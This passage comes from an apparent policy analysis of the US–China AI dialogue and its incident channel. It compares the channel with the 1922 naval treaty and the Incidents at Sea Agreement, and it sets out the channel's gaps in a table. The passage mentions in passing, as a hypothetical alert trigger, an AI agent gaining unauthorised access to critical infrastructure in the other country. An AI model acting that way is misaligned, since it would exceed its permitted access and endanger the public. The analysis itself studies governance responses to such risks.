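The two governments also disagree about what the bilateral dialogue is for. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether it would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua reported his reply in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

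The US government, which refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, rejects that approach. VOA reported that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Guardrails agreed with one rival are consistent with this position, because they would give no authority to an international body. Washington can treat a bilateral arrangement as a replacement for global rules, while Beijing presents it as an addition to them.

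The channel does not require them to settle this disagreement, though a more ambitious agreement might. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan says an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House argues that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when inaction does governments more political damage than cooperation. Leicht draws a similar conclusion from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race continued for years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He expects future AI agreements to be narrow reactions to particular shocks, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack.

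Waiting for a shock is risky. Leicht himself points to the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators ignored expert advice under public pressure to punish Germany. He therefore wants specialists to prepare short proposals in advance, so that leaders could adopt any of them on its own at a late-night meeting. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) go further in *Before the first AI crisis* and argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before a crisis begins.

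The history supports parts of both views. Governments created the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, but years of smaller collisions were enough to bring about the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the Mythos model led governments to revive the AI talks without a disaster. The Hainan collision supports Kelly and colleagues, because the United States and China already had a maritime agreement but had not built a working relationship their officials could rely on that morning. A crisis may persuade leaders to accept new limits, but they need to know before it starts whether the other side will answer their calls.

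### The channel and the five questions

| Question | Incidents at Sea Agreement | US–China AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| What act, by what date? | Specific rules for ships and aircraft, from the day of signing | Alerts about serious incidents; no public definition or time limit |
| Who owns it? | The two navies | Bessent and He lead the dialogue; no named office for the channel |
| Who checks, and how often? | Both navies, at an annual meeting | No announced procedure |
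| What follows a failure? | A complaint through attachés, then discussion among admirals | No announced consequence |
| How does it continue or change? | Automatic three-year renewals; joint consultations | No announced term or procedure |

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill without access to model weights. Each government could name a technical office that is staffed around the clock, and the two offices could exchange a test message every day. They could begin with one trigger, such as an agent's unauthorised access to critical infrastructure in the other country, and add others at a yearly review.

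Ownership may be the more serious weakness. Bessent and He have influence with their leaders, which helped start the AI dialogue, but they also run the trade negotiations. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway. But if a later dispute led either government to suspend the trade talks, the AI dialogue could stop too, unless the two governments had already handed it to officials with no part in those talks.
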